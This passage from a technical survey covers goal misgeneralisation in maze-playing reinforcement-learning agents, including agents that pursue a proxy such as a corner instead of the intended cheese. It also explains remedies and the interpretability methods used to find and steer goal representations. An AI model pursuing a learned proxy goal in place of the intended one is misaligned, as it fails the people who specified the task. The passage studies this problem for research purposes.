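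The first theorem generalises this example. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the goals and β the larger share in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop once the average return is within ε of the best possible. Suppose that in each separating level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C of the return available under the intended goal. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets the stopping condition in training, pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best return there. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in levels where the goals agree and at most 1 in the others, so its average training loss is at most α.

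According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum falls at most ε short of the best return on every mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. One policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε, which also bounds its regret in deployment.

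The first theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, not how likely training is to select the corner-seeker over the clumsy cheese-seeker. It also does not cover the extra dish grids, which change no return. Exact maximisation of average return would rule out a policy that loses reward in the separating levels for any positive α, but would permit the proxy when α is zero.

Besides a better objective, the second theorem requires an adversary that can produce levels that separate the goals, and a reward that is correct in those levels. The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything relevant about the level. Two levels might look the same but require opposite actions, so no policy has low regret in both. Training may then concentrate on this unavoidable regret and leave avoidable mistakes elsewhere uncorrected.

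Maximising regret also differs from minimising return. An adversary that minimises the agent's return can choose mazes in which a wall blocks the way to the cheese, so every policy scores zero and the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of mazes from the standard generator. The resulting agents did not become competent even in ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so choosing one does not help an adversary that maximises correctly measured regret.

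### Searching for the levels that matter

No practical method solves the minimax problem exactly. Unsupervised environment design approximates a solution by changing which levels the agent trains on as it learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels with two such methods. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. In the main experiments, these edits could move a wall or the mouse but could not turn a level where the goals agree into one where they disagree.

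Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. For comparison, the researchers also supplied the exact value, computed by a program that solves each maze. Such a program would rarely be available in a real task.

They trained agents in 13×13 mazes and varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points. They tested each agent on 256 levels drawn from the separating generator. In the corner game, ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to generalise correctly, while all the regret-based methods did so at 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every positive share tested. The agents that failed still scored well on the proxy goal, so they were still competent.

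The practical methods fell short in several ways:

- Every method that relied on estimated regret had a share of separating levels below which it failed. Replay can only repeat a level that it has already sampled, so it can do little when such levels almost never appear.
- In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The separating levels contain only three chests among ten keys, and an agent seldom earns a high return there by chance. The best return on record was therefore too low, and the levels the agent most needed appeared to have little regret.
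- Tests with the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze revealed blind spots, positions where some of the trained agents still did badly.

ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation when its edits could move the cheese freely, even when the original mixture contained no separating levels. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the researchers had designed an edit that changes exactly the feature that matters. In a task where nobody has thought of the proxy, the available edits may not expose it.

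Some of the benefit might come from more training. In the dish game with 0.1% separating levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps of ordinary training, which fits the first theorem if longer training reduces ε. At lower shares of separating levels, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods take longer per training step because the agent must also play the levels being evaluated. A run in the two cheese games took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for ordinary training.

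Two earlier remedies depend on other kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues applied ACE, an algorithm for concept extrapolation, to CoinRun. ACE searches for several reward functions that fit the training data but differ in unfamiliar situations. It needs observations, but not rewards, from levels where the coin has been moved, and a way to choose between the candidate reward functions. Their agent collected more coins than the standard agent.

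Nait El Barj and Sautory used a language model to identify situations where the maze agent was likely to fail and to compare the agent's attempts in them. They trained a new reward model on these comparisons, then used it to continue training the agent on the original mazes. The method needs no new rewards from the game, but the language model must already rank reaching the cheese above reaching the corner. The improvement was greatest when the cheese's position had varied somewhat in training, so that the two goals were partly distinguishable.

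### Predicting a goal from the training history

The theorems and remedies treat training as one process with one reward. Brown and Young study agents that learn one goal and then another, and try to predict their later preferences from that history. They trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Each object was black, red or blue, and was a cross, diamond, plus or ring. In training, colour and shape predicted the reward equally well.

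The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent further, each copy on one of eight red or black objects. This produced 108 agents. They trained another 190 with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 test objects, including objects with a new colour and new shapes, for 100 episodes per pair. For each episode, they recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

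The preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Such scores cannot fit circular preferences well, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Shape generally had more influence than colour, but individual features differed widely. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

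The order of training also mattered. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross kept its preference for blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

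Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It treats an agent's preferences as ten hidden numbers, w, which change during training. A vector φ records an object's colour and shape with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each of the others. The object's value, and the probability that the agent reaches it when it is alone in the maze, are

v = φ · Sw,  p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

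where S is a matrix shared by all the agents. Each training stage raises p + τh(p) by gradient ascent, where h is the uncertainty (entropy) of the outcome and τ controls its weight. Without a distractor, the process settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and a probability of about 0.81.

The matrix K = SSᵀ determines how training on one object changes the value of another. If φ is the training goal and φ′ is any other object or feature, training to convergence changes the value of φ′ by

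(1/τ − v(φ)) × (φ′ · Kφ) / (φ · Kφ)

The first factor is how far the goal's value is below its final level, and the second determines how the increase is divided between features. In the fitted K, the diagonal entries for cross, red and diamond are 8.88, 4.52 and 3.50. The off-diagonal entries are smaller and describe how training on one feature affects another. The table below shows four training histories calculated from these numbers, with all values starting at zero and the full value of the training goal set to 1.

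| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The first two rows reproduce the change in preference from shape to colour. In the third row, the first stage has already given the red cross a value of 0.42 because it is red. Only 0.58 is left to gain, so the cross shape ends at 0.25 instead of 0.67. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animal conditioning, which they call blocking. When one signal already predicts food, the animal learns little about a second signal presented with it. Brown and Young took the idea partly from models of this kind of learning.

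The model has 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. Its error, measured by KL divergence, would be zero if the predicted frequencies matched the observed ones. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome and 0.204 for a version that considered only the last training goal. The model can also predict preferences it was not fitted to. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

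The evidence for the effect of order is weaker. A version of the model that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.153, almost the same as the full model's. Brown and Young conclude that order explains only a small part of the differences between agents and that their model may not yet capture its effect properly.

These results refine the conjecture that agents learn to pursue simpler features. They suggest that each feature has its own strength, so it makes little sense to ask whether networks favour colour or shape in general. The agent in the 2022 line-and-gem experiment favoured colour, but that experiment used different objects and a different network, and the red line was often missing from the picture. The model measures which features have more influence but doesn't explain why a cross has more than a diamond. Unlike the earlier account, it also includes the effect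 of what the agent already values on a feature's influence. These experiments did not test the conjecture about denser proxies, because every goal gave a single reward at the end of an episode.

The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze. Each training history had only one random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone could reverse an agent's preference. Averaging over many histories reduces the effect of the seed, but comparisons between individual agents are less reliable. The model also adds up the values of separate visual features, and none of the training goals was a place, so it cannot predict when a mouse will prefer the top-right corner to the cheese.

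## Methods for looking inside a policy network

An agent's behaviour and training history narrow down the goals it might have, but they don't show what its network computes when it picks a direction in a maze. To find out, researchers study the network's activations and weights. Some of their methods support stronger claims than others, and the differences are clear in a network small enough to work out by hand.

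Suppose a mouse stands in a straight corridor with cheese at one end. Let c be 1 if the cheese is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The network has two internal units, A and B, which both take the value c. Its choice of direction follows

y = 2A + 0B,  P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

so the mouse goes right with probability 0.88 when the cheese is on the right and 0.12 when it is on the left. B encodes the cheese's position as accurately as A does, but has no effect on the action.

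### Probes

A linear probe is a separate classifier that reads a chosen fact from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. To build one, a researcher records the activations h for many inputs and labels each input with the fact t (here 1 for cheese on the right and 0 for cheese on the left). The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

and the researcher fits w and b by minimising the average of −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p). High accuracy on inputs left out of the fitting supports the claim that the activations contain the fact in a linearly readable form. In the toy network, a probe on A alone is right every time, and so is a probe on B alone. Neither result shows which unit moves the mouse.

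A probe can also succeed because the fact was already easy to read from the input. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of classifier on the observation and compare the two accuracies. In the corridor, a single yellow pixel could reveal the cheese's side, so this input-only baseline would also be right every time. The probe would then show only that the network had kept the information. The comparison is more useful for facts that are harder to compute from the input, such as the future path of a box, which Bush and colleagues look for in a Sokoban agent. Keeping the probe linear also helps, because a large nonlinear classifier might work out the answer itself.

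In their survey of this field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in networks' activations. They caution that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

### Ablation, patching and a redundant unit

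To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by setting it to zero, and measures the change in output:

effect of A = y(A, B) − y(0, B)

When the cheese is on the right, setting A to zero lowers y from 2 to 0, and the mouse becomes equally likely to go either way. Setting B to zero changes nothing. Ablation therefore distinguishes the two units, which the probe could not do.

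Activation patching replaces a component's value with its value from another input. If the mouse is in the maze with cheese on the right but A takes its value from the maze with cheese on the left, y becomes −2 and the mouse probably goes left. This supports a more specific claim than ablation does, namely that A carries the information that makes the output differ between these two mazes. Patching also gives A a value it takes in ordinary runs, whereas ablation sets it to zero, which never happens in an ordinary run. In a real network, later layers may respond oddly to a zero they have never received, so some researchers ablate a component by substituting its average value.

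Now add a third unit, C, which also equals c and also feeds the action, and let the output saturate:

y = clip(2A + 0B + 2C, −2, 2)

The mouse behaves exactly as before, but the experiments with the cheese on the right give different results.

| Intervention | P(right) without C | P(right) with C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Set A to zero | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Set B to zero | 0.88 | 0.88 |
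| Set A and C to zero | – | 0.50 |
| Patch A from the other maze | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Patch A and C from the other maze | – | 0.12 |

With C present, ablating A has no effect even though A feeds the action, because C alone is enough to bring y to its limit of 2. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the three matters. Patching A does have an effect here, because its new value opposes C's. With other kinds of redundancy, patching could also miss a cause, and testing every combination of units is impossible in a large network. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused.

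### Steering vectors and weights

A steering vector changes many activations at once. The usual recipe subtracts the average activations under one condition from those under another, then adds the difference to a new run:

s = h̄(cheese right) − h̄(cheese left),  h′ = h + ks

where k sets the strength. For units A, B and C, s is (2, 2, 2). With the cheese on the left and k equal to 1, the activations change from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1), and the mouse probably goes right. The experiment shows that this direction in activation space can control the action. It doesn't show that every component of the direction matters, since s includes the inert unit B.

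Steering can also succeed by bypassing the mechanism that normally makes the choice. Suppose a fourth unit is zero in every real maze but has a large weight into y. Raising it would turn the mouse round, even though the unit does not affect its ordinary behaviour. The risk grows with k, because a large k pushes activations outside the range that real inputs produce.

The alternative is to read the weights directly. In the toy network, A, B and C have coefficients of 2, 0 and 2, so A and C can affect the action and B cannot, whatever maze the mouse is in. No finite set of ablations could establish this for every possible input. Weights can also reveal a procedure. If the largest weight in a 3×3 filter is on the left-hand neighbour, the filter copies a mark one cell to the right each time the network applies it, so repeated use would extend a path across the grid.

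However, weights alone do not show which inputs occur, so the fourth unit's large weight would look important. Weights are also hard to interpret without knowing what the units they connect represent, and effects are hard to trace through many nonlinear layers. Researchers who read weights therefore usually start with probes or interventions.

### Saliency maps as explanations

Attribution divides responsibility for an output among the inputs or activations that produced it. A saliency map shows these attributions over the input image. The simplest saliency map shows the size of the gradient, |∂y/∂xᵢ|, which is the output's sensitivity to pixel i. A perturbation map shows how much the output changes when one region at a time is blurred, while an object map shows the effect of hiding whole objects.

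Gradients can be zero even for units that contribute to the output. In the toy network, with C present and the cheese on the right, 2A + 2C is 4, well past the limit of 2, so a small change in any unit has no effect on y, and all three gradients are zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradient while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. A and C each have a gradient of 2 over the first half of that path and 0 over the second, so each gets a score of 1. B gets 0, and the scores add up to the full output of 2.

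Even a correctly computed saliency map can mislead readers about why an agent acts as it does. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. All 46 took the bright areas to be where the agent was focusing, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

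Atrey and colleagues tested some explanations of this kind on agents trained to play Atari games. They altered the game, for instance by moving an object, because blurring pixels produces pictures that the game would never show. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the saliency map highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel was still there but its saliency changed. This is evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels, but the agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels in particular places, which a network with separate weights for each location could easily do.

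In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to that in the unaltered game. The agent did depend on the score display in some way, but the saliency map gave almost no indication of how its behaviour would change. They also tested their impression that enemies were more salient when close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, saliency and distance were almost unrelated, and moving the enemies nearer or further away barely changed their saliency. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need a separate test.

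### Finding and removing features in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an agent trained on the original version of CoinRun. After about 2 billion steps of training with PPO, the agent failed only about one level in 200. To make the network easier to study, the researchers cut it to five convolutional layers and removed the residual connections, so that all information had to pass through every layer. The features they could interpret were concentrated in the third convolutional layer.

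Collecting the coin is the only source of reward, so the critic's estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level, discounted for time. The researchers searched for the features behind this estimate in three steps:

1. They passed a few thousand game pictures through the network and used integrated gradients to calculate how much each activation in the third layer contributed to the estimate. If a is the layer's activations and F computes the estimate from them, the contributions are ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα ⊙ a, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. They add up to F(a) − F(0).
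2. They compressed the results with non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for a few combinations of channels that together account for most of the contributions. Most combinations turned out to be close to a single channel.
3. They collected the picture patches that activated each combination most strongly and labelled it by eye.

This produced features for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left, and one feature that responded to both the agent and enemies moving right. By colouring each picture with the features' contributions, the researchers could explain some of the critic's errors. In one frame the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, apparently because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin. In another it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent looked like a buzzsaw.

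They tested two of the labels by editing the network. If v is a feature's direction in activation space, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation that lies along v. Multiplying the next layer's weights by P builds this ablation permanently into the network. If the buzzsaw label is right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

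| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits mainly caused the predicted failure. Removing the left-moving enemy feature also led to more collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence than a picture that highlights buzzsaws, because they show that the agent's behaviour depends on the features. They also link the critic to the actor, since the researchers chose the features for their effect on the critic's estimate and then found that removing them changed the agent's actions.

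The last row shows a redundancy like that of unit C. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the increase in failures caused by hiding the buzzsaws altogether. Repeated editing reached about 50% before it began to damage other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Hilton and colleagues did not report a similar edit for the coin feature, which would be the most relevant one for goal misgeneralisation. The coin feature's positive contribution to the critic's estimate is hard to interpret, because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. In the researchers' example, the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions behave alike in training, but attribution would give opposite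 signs for the wall. A feature can therefore respond reliably to coins even if the agent would run past a coin placed elsewhere.

### Training diversity and interpretable features

Hilton and colleagues also asked why clear features appeared only in the middle of the network. CoinRun's generator varies how objects are arranged, but the game has few distinct visual patterns and simple rules of motion. The interpretable features concerned objects and their locations, the level at which the training data varied. From this they proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level, such as visual patterns, objects or rules of motion, if and only if the training data varies enough at that level. When training is narrow, an agent can earn as much reward by memorising patterns as by learning general features, so training doesn't favour the general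 ones.

To test the idea, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how interpretable the networks' features were. On average, they rated 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, 14% for 1,000 levels, 68% for 10,000 and 84% for 100,000. Success on unfamiliar levels rose from about 63% to 99% over the same range. With only 100 levels, the critic seemed to have memorised how many steps were left, using irrelevant background objects as cues.

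The judgements were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher counted 52.5% of features as interpretable and the other counted 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network was trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven. If it holds, a network trained on the cheese maze might have clear features for walls and corridors, because the layouts vary widely. Its features that separate the cheese from the corner might be much harder to interpret, because the cheese stays in one region.

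### Descriptive maps of a maze network

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used saliency maps and action probabilities to study one of the Langosco group's maze networks in custom mazes. With the cheese at the bottom left, the saliency map was brightest around the mouse and across the top-right region and only faint at the cheese, and the mouse moved right with probability 69%. In a maze without cheese, the mouse moved up with a probability above 80%. To check whether the mouse simply preferred going up, they built a maze where the path to the top-right corner began with a step to the left, and the mouse took that step with probability 96%.

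Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner was a stopping point on the way to the cheese. When they placed the mouse in the corner with a straightforward path to the cheese on its left, it moved left with a probability below 10% and down with about 51%, which counts against the idea, at least in that maze. The most informative results come from changing the maze and recording the mouse's response, which requires no saliency map. The saliency maps were hard to read consistently. In a maze where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the corner, Trim and Grayston describe the activation near the cheese first as high and then as minimal.

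The researchers examined the network's layers in two ways. They viewed the first layer's channels one at a time and saw responses to walls, paths and corners, but no channel clearly picked out the cheese. They then treated the 64 channel values at each position as a point in 64-dimensional space, grouped nearby points, and coloured the maze by group. In the same layer, this method isolated the cheese, as well as the mouse, straight paths and several types of corner. Information about the cheese was spread across channels, so viewing them one at a time was not enough to find it.

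In a slightly deeper layer, the groups around the mouse seemed to extend along nearby corridors. Trim and Grayston suggest that the network may be starting to flood-fill the maze, spreading outwards from the mouse one stretch of path at a time, but they describe the concepts at this layer as fuzzy and say they need further investigation. Automatic grouping worked poorly near the middle of the network, where one method put a large share of positions into a single group and left the others ungrouped.

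These observations are compatible with several mechanisms. Overlapping 3×3 filters spread information from the mouse to neighbouring cells, whether or not the network uses it to find a route. To support the flood-fill account, researchers would have to show that blocking the spreading pattern part-way along a corridor changes the mouse's choice, or find weights that carry the pattern along paths and stop it at walls. The faint saliency of the cheese is inconclusive too. Trim and Grayston suggest that the network may ignore the cheese at this stage, but Mini and colleagues found channels that track it near the middle of the network.

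### Sparse autoencoders

Looking at single channels works only if each channel represents one thing. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes why this often fails: a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these quantities without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then to rebuild x from f. The standard form, given in *SAEPO* (2026), is

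f = σ(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec f + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where σ is a function such as one that sets negative values to zero, and S is usually the sum of the absolute values in f. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few entries. The columns of W_dec are directions in activation space, which researchers try to label by looking at the inputs that activate them.

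In the toy network, A, B and C always change together, so an SAE would probably learn one entry for "cheese right" and another for "cheese left". Removing the active entry would affect all three units at once, which would avoid the redundancy problem. But the SAE could not show that B is inert, because it learns only which activations occur together.

Real SAEs have two further problems, which *Methodological disaster zone* calls faithfulness and uniqueness. Because of the pressure towards sparsity, the reconstruction always loses something, and the solution is not unique. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

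It is also hard to compare the quality of SAEs because nobody knows the true features of a real network. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs on language models, partly using artificial activations built from known features. One measure, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing the entries linked to one category damages a classifier for that category more than classifiers for others. In some settings, its scores fell as SAEs received more training. Another, spurious correlation removal, ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The most reliable measure trains classifiers on a handful of SAE entries across 113 datasets, but even this separated variants of the same design poorly.

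SAEs that have learned little can also score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs partly frozen at random values. When classifiers could use five entries, the partly frozen SAEs scored only 3–8% lower. A probe's success on SAE entries is therefore weak evidence that the entries match the network's own units of computation.

Most of this evidence comes from language models, and less work has been done on reinforcement learning agents. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer agent that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent tries a placement, learns whether the game accepts it, and switches rules after a rejection. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations. For each concept, they selected the entries for which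 the concept was present at least 80% of the times the entry was active. At least one selected entry was active in about 79% of decisions involving a given shape and 100% of those involving a given bucket.

Combining the entries inflates this coverage because their false alarms add up. When any entry selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time. The SAE was also trained to predict the agent's actions, which include the choice of bucket, so some of the match comes from the training objective. Individual entries were easier to interpret, including one for sending circles to bucket 1 at the start of an episode, when the agent was testing a rule. But Tan and colleagues don't report changing an entry and observing the agent's next move, so their evidence is correlational.

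*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that robot policies may not contain clean, transferable concepts for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to recover. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that, in a network trained on Heist, SAEs revealed no interpretable structure beyond what the original channels had shown.

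## How the maze network represents the cheese in its middle layers

Mini and colleagues studied one of the Langosco group's maze networks, which was trained on mazes with the cheese placed at random within the top-right 5×5 squares. They began with the mouse's behaviour, because it goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. They then found single channels near the middle of the network that each mark the cheese's position, and they could often change where the mouse went by editing those channels.

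### When the mouse goes for the cheese

In each maze, one path leads from the mouse's starting square at the bottom left to the cheese, and one leads to the top-right corner. The square where the two paths split is the decision square, and the mouse's turn there shows whether it prefers the cheese or the corner. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, so the maze can't be used to test the mouse's preference.

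Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, even though the cheese was always outside the region where it had appeared in training, so the network is far from seeking only the corner. In some mazes the mouse settled well short of the corner without reaching the cheese.

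To find out what the choice depends on, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether the mouse reaches the cheese. It has the same form as a linear probe, but takes measured features of the maze as inputs instead of activations. They tried 11 features, ten of which were distances between five pairs of landmarks, measured both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. Six features predicted the outcome better than always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese, and all six were distances from the cheese to something else. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not improve on that guess by itself.

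These distances are strongly correlated with each other. The correlation between the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese, for example, is 0.886. With features this similar, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight without either meaning much. The researchers therefore refitted the model on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only the features whose weights never changed sign. Three features met this criterion, and all three have negative weights in the final model.

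| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict that the mouse reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All six useful distances | 84.1% |
| The three stable distances | 82.4% |
| The three, minus straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| The three, minus path distance from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| The three, minus straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

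The cheese's distance from the top-right corner matters most in whether the mouse fetches it. In one example maze, the mouse makes a four-square detour to fetch cheese on its way to the top right. In another, it passes up cheese only two squares from its starting point at the bottom left.

The more surprising feature is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. This distance wouldn't affect an agent that simply discounted future reward, because discounting depends only on the number of steps. If the mouse is more likely to fetch cheese that is close in the picture, even among mazes with equally long walks, then something besides the length of the walk must be influencing it. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visibly close to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it. This is plausible because the network's convolutions pass information between neighbouring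 parts of the picture, so the mouse and a nearby piece of cheese can affect the same cells early in the network, even with a wall between them.

The evidence that straight-line distance affects the agent is weaker than the evidence that path distance does. Leaving out straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and when the team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not lower accuracy at all. They also fitted the three-feature model to 13 of the networks, using about 550 mazes for each. Path distance to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner had negative weights in all 13. The weight on straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

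The researchers also tested path length by editing a maze to lengthen the corridor to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, which shows that path length affects the turn itself. The regression alone could not show this, because it predicts whether the mouse arrives, and a longer walk gives the mouse more chances to go astray after a correct first turn. Mazes that change only the straight-line distance are harder to build, and the team's attempts gave mixed results.

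Mini and colleagues take the predictability of the choice as evidence that the network pursues several goals and that features of the maze determine which one prevails. A single, more complicated goal could also make the choice predictable. The team sketched one in which the agent gains value at every step from being near the corner, gets a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts the future, and ignores that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would also favour cheese near the corner and cheese a short walk away. The team doubted that this goal would fit the data in detail but had not tested it.

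### Eleven channels that mark the cheese

The examined layer comes after the first residual unit of the network's second block. It has 128 channels of 16×16 cells, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each cell corresponds to about one and a half maze squares in each direction.

The researchers moved the cheese around a maze and found 11 channels whose activation patterns moved with it. In channel 55, the clearest example, the activation is usually around 0.6 at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere. The researchers picked the channels by eye and would have missed any that represented the cheese only faintly or diffusely, so 11 is a lower bound on the number in the layer.

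At this depth, each cell's receptive field is a patch of the picture at most 45 pixels wide, or about 18 squares of the largest mazes. In large mazes, the mouse and the cheese can be further apart than that, in which case no cell in this layer can depend on both. These channels can then mark the cheese but cannot yet reflect whether it is worth reaching from the mouse's position.

To test whether the channels affect the mouse's behaviour, Mini and colleagues patched them with activations from other mazes. They hypothesised that the 11 channels influence the action only through the cheese's position. If so, patching in activations from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour, while patching in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

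The researchers tested on 200 mazes whether this changed the most probable action at the decision square. It did in 40% of cases when the cheese had been elsewhere in the source maze, and in 11% when it had been in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the network uses the position these channels carry. Even if the network relied entirely on these channels to locate the cheese, the action would not change every time, since the new position may require the same turn as the old one, or be so remote that the mouse would ignore real cheese there. In the researchers' examples, patching in cheese near the training region drew the mouse to it, while patching it in far from that region mostly sent the mouse to the top right.

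The 11% shows that the hypothesis is not exactly right. When the cheese is in the same place, the two mazes differ in walls and corridors, so the channels must carry a little of that information too. A second measurement suggests that the hypothesis needs more than a small correction. For each of 30 mazes, the researchers computed the action probabilities at every open square and averaged how much patching changed them. As a control, they also patched 11 channels chosen at random from the rest.

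| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese at a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position makes a difference for the chosen channels and hardly any for the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But patching the chosen channels causes a change of 0.88 points even when the cheese stays in place, and moving the cheese adds only 0.38, so by this measure most of the effect comes from something other than the cheese. Mini and colleagues admit that the result is weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the action overall, and that averaging over all squares hides big changes at a few important ones. The second explanation is persuasive because most squares in a maze are in corridors,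 where the mouse has few options. The decision-square figures are therefore a better test of what the channels do when the mouse has a choice.

### Steering the mouse with one activation

If the network gets the cheese's position from these channels, writing a false position into them should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. They had tuned this value by hand on one maze, and it is about nine times the channel's normal value at the cheese. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation's position. In other cases it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

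To measure this, they used the normalised path probability. For a target square t steps from the start, it is

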